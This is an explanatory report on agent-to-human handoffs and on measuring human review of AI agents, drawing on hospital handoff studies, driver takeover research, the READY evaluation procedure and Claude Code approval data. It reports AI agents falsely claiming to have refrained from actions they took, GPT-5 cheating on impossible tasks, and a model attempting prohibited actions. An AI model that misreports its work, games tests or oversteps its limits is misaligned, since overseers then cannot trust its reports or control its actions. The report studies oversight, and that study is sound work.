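A false statement in a handoff can do more harm than a missing one, because the next person has no reason to check it. In the AgentAbstain benchmark, agents sometimes claimed to have refrained from an action they had carried out. A person who believed this would repeat the action. The opposite error is to report an unfinished step as complete. Li and colleagues point out that a successor might then skip work that still needs doing, and that the false record could pass through several more handoffs.

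One precaution is to take facts from the program's log instead of the model's memory. KC and Budathoki had a program fill in some fields of their structured notes, such as the changed files and the last test command, and had the model write the rest. They also told successors to treat the note as historical evidence and to check the files before relying on it.

Even a correct record doesn't guarantee correct behaviour. Li and colleagues tested six successor models on 19 tasks in which the handoff clearly stated that the previous agent had already updated an address. The models repeated the update in 2 of 114 runs when given the structured note and in none when given the end of the transcript. Two cases are too few to show that the structured format caused the error. Repeating an address update is usually harmless, unlike buying the same ticket twice.

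### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals hand over patients at every change of shift, and researchers have studied these handoffs for much longer than those by agents. A widely used scheme is I-PASS, whose name stands for its five parts:

- illness severity
- patient summary
- action list
- situational awareness, which includes what might go wrong and what to do about it
- synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back

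In 2014, Amy Starmer and colleagues published a study of doctors in specialist training at children's hospitals, comparing care before and after the hospitals introduced I-PASS. According to *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events (harm to patients that better care could have avoided) fell by 30%. These are large reductions, but I-PASS was part of a package of changes, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The study therefore doesn't show how much the five headings contributed on their own.

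A later study shows that better handoffs don't always lead to measurably better outcomes. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) scored 705 electronic handoffs from before the scheme was introduced and up to 18 months afterwards. Eight of the nine elements they looked for had improved by the end, but they found no statistically significant change in complications such as urinary tract infections, or in the rate of return to hospital within 30 or 90 days. The scheme may still have affected patients, since complications have many causes that a handoff can't influence.

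The hospital evidence supports using a predictable structure for handovers and checking that the recipient has understood. The employee in the travel example could repeat back, "First check for a ticket for seat 14A, then restore the old flight before 11:30 if there isn't one." This would reveal any misunderstanding while there is still time to correct it.

The effect seen in handoffs between doctors would probably differ in size when an agent hands a task to an employee. Both doctors have similar training, the first can answer questions, and the second can examine the patient. The employee may know nothing about the task, and the agent may answer a question about its own actions incorrectly.

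### Evidence from automated driving

Research on automated driving deals with people who take over from a machine. In conditionally automated driving, drivers can do other things until the car asks them to take control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, separates three quantities:

- the takeover time, which is how long the driver needs
- the time budget, which is how long the driver has
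- the takeover outcome, which is how well the driver then handles the situation

At 120 km/h, a car travels about 33 metres a second. A warning ten seconds before an obstacle gives the driver about 330 metres. If the driver needs six seconds to take over, the car covers about 200 of those metres first.

*A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* finds that drivers who are busy with something else generally take longer to respond, and that response times can vary between people doing the same thing. The systematic review therefore suggests that the car should predict how long the driver will need and adjust the time it allows to match.

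The times themselves don't carry over to office work, because grabbing a steering wheel has little in common with reading about a cancelled booking. Unlike a moving car, an agent can also usually stop and wait, but the airline's deadline still applies. The employee's time budget is 54 minutes, from 10:36 to 11:30. Someone who notices the message after 40 minutes and needs another 20 to understand it will miss the deadline.

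Average response times can hide this problem. If employees respond after 30 minutes on average, but one in five takes more than an hour, at least a fifth of such handoffs will fail. An agent that knows the deadline could ask earlier, or ask someone else if it gets no reply.

Very few experiments, if any, have directly tested how well people take over unfinished tasks from language-model agents. In the studies by KC and Budathoki and by Li and colleagues, other agents took over the tasks. Those agents could read a long log in seconds and had no other work to interrupt, so the results can't predict how people would do.

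### How to measure a handoff

The simplest check is to compare the handoff with what it should contain. Stenquist and colleagues did this for nine elements of a hospital handoff. For an agent's handoff, one can also check it against the logs and count false or missing claims. This takes little effort, but it doesn't show whether the next person can use the information.

Time to resume measures how long the receiver takes to make the first correct new step. It should be compared with a baseline, such as the time a person would take to do the task without the agent. Suppose an employee needs 15 minutes to rebook a flight from scratch, 25 to take over from the agent with the poor note, and 8 to take over with the adequate one. Compared with never using the agent, the employee loses 10 minutes with the poor note and saves 7 with the adequate one.

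An employee can resume the task quickly but buy a duplicate ticket, so a short time isn't always good. Evaluators therefore have to consider the time together with repeated work and errors after the takeover.

Repeated work includes searches, tests and tool calls that the agent had already done. KC and Budathoki estimated it indirectly, by comparing the steps successors needed with and without an account of the earlier work. But some repetition is useful, since checking again whether a ticket exists may prevent a double payment. A measure should therefore count duplicate searches separately from duplicate purchases.

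Errors after the takeover should also be compared with the state of the task at the handoff. In KC and Budathoki's experiment, the first agent had already solved the task at 61 of the 181 handoff points, so the successor only had to avoid breaking anything. Another 110 tasks were unfinished, and the remaining 10 had damage to repair. Successors given only the files finished just 13.6% to 23.6% of the unfinished tasks. Qwen solved 84 tasks in this condition, or 46.4% overall, but at least 58 of those came from the other two groups, so the overall rate greatly overstates how well it finished another agent's work.

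The same experimental design would work with people. Researchers could freeze a half-finished task, give different people different handoffs, and record how long they take, what they repeat and what goes wrong. They would have to separate mistakes the agent had already made, such as cancelling too early, from those the person made because of the handoff.

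## Measuring the agent and its reviewers together

A company that uses an agent has to decide how many of the agent's cases people should review. A risk-coverage curve isn't enough to decide this, because it leaves out how often the reviewers are right and what their time costs. One can redraw the curve for the whole system by plotting reliability (1 minus system risk) against the share of cases people review.

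The table does this for the earlier ten cases, in which the classifier is wrong at ranks 5, 8 and 10. It assumes that reviewers get 90% of their cases right, that running the model costs €1 per case and that a review costs €10.

| Cases reviewed | Selective risk | Reliability of the whole system | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 70% | €1 |
| 10% | 22.2% | 79% | €2 |
| 30% | 14.3% | 87% | €4 |
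| 60% | 0% | 94% | €7 |
| 100% | undefined | 90% | €11 |

When a person reviews 60% of cases, the model answers only cases it gets right. Each further review replaces a right answer with one that has a 10% chance of being wrong, so reliability falls while the cost keeps rising. The cheapest way to reach 85% reliability is to review 30% of cases.

### How READY works

READY, short for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, is a procedure for choosing such a setting and testing whether it holds up. Chatrath and colleagues published it in September 2026. Most of them work at Scale AI, which sells evaluation services and so has a commercial interest in companies testing agents this way. The procedure has five steps:

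1. Define success for the task. This can be a right answer alone, or a right answer that the agent reached by an acceptable process.
2. Run the agent on sample cases, save the runs, and split the cases at random into two halves.
3. On the first half, find the cheapest review policy that meets the reliability target. If every review costs the same, this is the policy with the fewest reviews.
4. Freeze the policy.
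5. Apply it to the second half and compute a lower bound on its reliability. The policy qualifies only if this bound reaches the target.

If the policy fails, nobody may adjust it and try again on the same cases. A changed policy needs new ones.

Chatrath and colleagues tried this with 16 agent systems and 750 questions about patient records. One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the record, applies the clinical standard and returns "yes", "no" or one of two "indeterminate" verdicts, along with its confidence. A correct "indeterminate" counts as a success, not an abstention. The review policy accepts verdicts above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician.

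The table shows five of the systems with a reliability target of 76%. The accuracy figures come from the first half of the cases and the other columns from the second.

| System | Accuracy without review | Cases reviewed | Estimated reliability | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
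| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

GLM-5.2 needed the least review, and its estimated reliability was just above the target, but it didn't qualify because its lower bound was too low. Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified but didn't save any work. It produced only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that met the target on the first half sent every case to a clinician.

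### Why so much review buys so few points

Reviewing 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases gained much more than the three points between 72.8% and the 76% target. The policy's estimated reliability was 82.8%, and the published breakdown by verdict implies that GPT-5.4 alone was right on only 69.3% of the second half. The policy went so far past the target mainly because Chatrath and colleagues required a safety margin of five points on the first half, so GPT-5.4 had to reach 81% there. Across all systems and a range of targets, 95% of policies qualified with this margin and only 46% without it.

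Reviewers' mistakes also limit what a review can achieve. No clinician reviewed these cases, so the study assumes that clinicians would get 90% of them right, whichever cases they received. On average, reviewing a wrong verdict then adds 0.9 right answers, and reviewing a right one loses 0.1. No policy in the study can have a reliability above 90%.

The third reason is that GPT-5.4's confidence is a poor guide to its errors. Its AUROC was 0.601, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Starting from an accuracy of 72.8% and with the same reviewers, one can calculate how much review a perfect and a random ranking would need:

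| Ranking of the cases | Review needed for 76% | Review needed for 81% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect (only wrong verdicts go to review) | 3.6% | 9.1% |
| Random | 18.6% | 47.7% |

GPT-5.4's 39.2% is much closer to the figure for a random ranking than to the figure for a perfect one. Sonnet 5, with an AUROC of 0.681, needed 29.6%, compared with about 49% for a random ranking.

The margin led to more review than Sonnet 5 needed to meet the 76% target. The policy chosen for a lower target of 71% sent only 12.0% of cases to review, less than half as many as the policy chosen for 76%, yet its lower bound on the second half of the cases was 78.3%. Nobody could have known this before looking at those cases. For GPT-5.4, the policy for the 71% target sent 12.5% of cases to review and still failed despite the margin, with a lower bound of 69.3%.

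The difference between the two systems depends heavily on the assumed reviewers:

| Assumed accuracy of reviewers | GPT-5.4, cases reviewed | Sonnet 5, cases reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

It almost disappears with perfect reviewers. Real reviewers may well be less than 90% accurate on the cases an agent finds hardest, as the people sorting escalated animal photographs were. Chatrath and colleagues therefore also calculate the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each frozen policy would still qualify, which is 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for Sonnet 5. A hospital could compare its own clinicians' accuracy with these numbers before relying on either system.

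Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were equally accurate only on the first half, which the team used to choose the pair. On the second half, the breakdown by verdict implies accuracies of 75.2% for Sonnet 5 and 69.3% for GPT-5.4. The study presents them as equally accurate systems that differ in how well they rank their answers, but Sonnet 5 may be the more accurate system. The thresholds came from the first half, so the accuracy gap on the second half doesn't explain the difference in review.

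The result depends on choices made before the test, including what counts as success. About 22% of all runs had a serious flaw in how the agent reached its verdict. When success also required a sound process, the share of cases needing review rose to 41.6% for Sonnet 5 and 46.9% for GPT-5.4, and from about 38% to 100% for two Gemini Flash models.

The other check replaced the review policy with one that always sends "indeterminate" verdicts to a clinician and applies the threshold only to the rest. On average, this needed slightly fewer reviews (48.9% instead of 53.0%), although Chatrath and colleagues had expected it to waste them. "Indeterminate" verdicts were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for the others, and the agents' confidence didn't fully reflect the difference.

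### Replaying saved runs

In the clinical study, a clinician would see a case only after the agent had finished it, so changing the threshold changes who decides the case but not what the agent did. Chatrath and colleagues ran each system once on each case, which took 12,000 runs. They calculated everything else from the saved records, including comparisons of 496 combinations of system and target under each of five assumptions about the reviewers.

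Replaying doesn't work when people step in during a task, because changing the agent's threshold changes what happens next. Each threshold produces its own list of confidence scores and outcomes, so one can't trace a risk-coverage curve by moving a threshold along a single list.

Suppose a travel-booking agent has made 100 bookings without help, and its confidence fell below 70% at some point in 40 of them. The table shows what might happen if the agent instead asked a person whenever its confidence fell that low. It compares a replay, which assumes that people resolve 90% of escalated bookings, with what new runs might show.

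| | Replay | New runs |
|---|---|---|
| Bookings without a question | 60 (54 succeed) | 60 (54 succeed) |
| Bookings with a question | 40 (36 succeed) | 40 (30 succeed) |
| Questions to people | 40 | 90 |
| Reliability | 90% | 84% |

The first row of the replay should be right, because nobody would have interrupted those bookings, but it may be wrong if the agent behaves differently when it knows that it can ask. In ImpossibleBench, for instance, GPT-5 cheated far less often when it could flag a task for a person. The saved runs also leave out the second or third question that the agent would often ask, and the fact that some answers would arrive after the last seat had gone.

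Evaluators therefore have to run or simulate each policy separately. Testing 20 thresholds on 375 cases takes 7,500 runs of one agent, whereas a replay needs only 375. Chatrath and colleagues describe how READY would handle such policies but leave large-scale tests to future work. Simulated reviewers would make these tests cheaper, but a policy tuned on a simulated colleague who is always right and answers at once, like the one in HiL-Bench, would probably ask real people too often.

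### Queues and approval by habit

The cost calculation in the clinical study treats every review alike, however many arrive. Real reviewers have limited time. Suppose an agent completes 24 audits an hour, and the only clinician on duty can review 10 an hour on average. With Sonnet 5's review rate, 7.1 cases an hour reach the clinician. With GPT-5.4's rate, it is 9.4. If cases arrive at random and review times vary widely, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from a case's arrival to the decision:

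time = 1 / (cases the reviewer can handle per hour − cases that arrive per hour)

The delay is 21 minutes with Sonnet 5 and 1 hour 41 minutes with GPT-5.4, so a third more review makes it about five times as long. If 10 or more cases arrived per hour, the queue would keep growing. The longer delay hardly matters for an audit of old records, but it is far too long for the travel agent whose airline allows less than an hour to restore a cancelled booking.

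Reviewers can also keep up by looking less closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Claude Code, the company's programming agent, by default asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

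Careful reviewers can have a high approval rate, just as careless ones can. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests. Measuring how closely people look requires planting dangerous requests and counting how many they stop.

Anthropic had a research company test whether people stop dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, the company replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier that can approve commands instead of the user blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). It missed six of those that the testers stopped, so using both would have stopped 89.6%.

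The company published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Those who saw 50 requests may also have differed from the others in ways besides tiredness. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the classifier would block.

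Many users stop approving individual steps. New users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study of how people use agents. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that this rises to over 40% by a user's 750th session. But experienced users interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They may be watching for trouble instead of approving each step, which approval rates alone wouldn't show.

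### When more escalation raises system risk

We can use the testers' results to work out what happens when an agent asks for approval more often. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day, 10 of them dangerous, and a person must approve those with the highest risk scores. The 50 highest-scoring actions include 8 of the dangerous ones, and the top 100 include 9. The dangerous actions are spread evenly over the day. The person stops 17% of the dangerous actions among the first 50 requests and 5% of those in later requests.

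| Requests for approval | Dangerous actions among them | Share stopped | Dangerous actions carried out | System risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 10 | 1.00% |
| 50 | 8 | 17% | 8.64 | 0.86% |
| 100 | 9 | 11% | 9.01 | 0.90% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5.6% | 9.44 | 0.94% |

Asking the person about 100 actions is worse than asking about 50, and asking about everything is worse still. Going from 50 to 100 requests shows the person one more dangerous action, but the share of dangerous actions they stop, out of those they see, falls by about a third. If that share had stayed at 17% regardless of the number of requests, asking about everything would have been the safest policy.

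The sudden drop after 50 requests is a simplification, and a gradual decline would change the best number of requests. In either case, a reviewer's accuracy depends on how much the agent escalates. READY's formula for reliability allows for this, but the clinical study uses the same 90% reliability for every policy. A company could measure this effect by planting known errors among real cases at several workloads.

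### Stopping and harm in the same test

Most safety tests record either harm or safe stopping, but not both. In Bouke's audit of 102 tests, 87 recorded harm in a broad sense, meaning an effect outside the agent's permitted scope or a violation of the task's specification. Only 20 recorded harm and safe stopping as separate outcomes.

Bouke argues that tests should measure the two together because they compete. An agent that has stopped can do no more harm, whereas one that keeps trying gets another chance to do some. Suppose that at each attempt a run has a probability e of ending in harm, g of ending because the agent stops safely, d of ending because a monitor stops it, and s of ending in success. If these probabilities stay constant and add up to h, the chance of harm within K attempts is

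(e / h) · [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

In a hypothetical case, two unmonitored agents attempt the same impossible task, so s is 0. Each agent has a 1% chance of doing harm at every attempt.

| Chance of a safe stop per attempt | Harm within 10 attempts | Harm within 50 attempts | Harm with no limit on attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1% | 31.8% | 50% |
| 9% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 10% |

The first agent does about three times as much harm over 50 attempts, but a test that allows only 10 makes the agents look similar. The whole difference comes from stopping, which a test that records only harm can't show. A reviewer who ends runs has the same effect in this formula as an agent that stops by itself, so one test could compare them. The test would also need tasks that can be completed, since an agent that always stops immediately does no harm.

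The harm rate also depends on the agent's environment. Bouke cites an experiment in which one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs but carried them out in only 41%. An agent can therefore look safe in testing because the environment blocks its actions, then cause more damage in a less secure one. Only 11 of the 102 tests scored blocked attempts separately from successful ones.

Combining harm with other results in one score hides rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from 1. An agent that causes a catastrophe of maximum severity (1) in 1% of runs and behaves safely in the rest scores 0.99. They therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate requirement.

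READY also allows a company to set a separate limit on severe losses, though the clinical study doesn't use one. Checking such a limit takes much more data than estimating an average loss. In a test with 375 cases, an estimate of the average loss in the worst 1% would be based on only about four cases.
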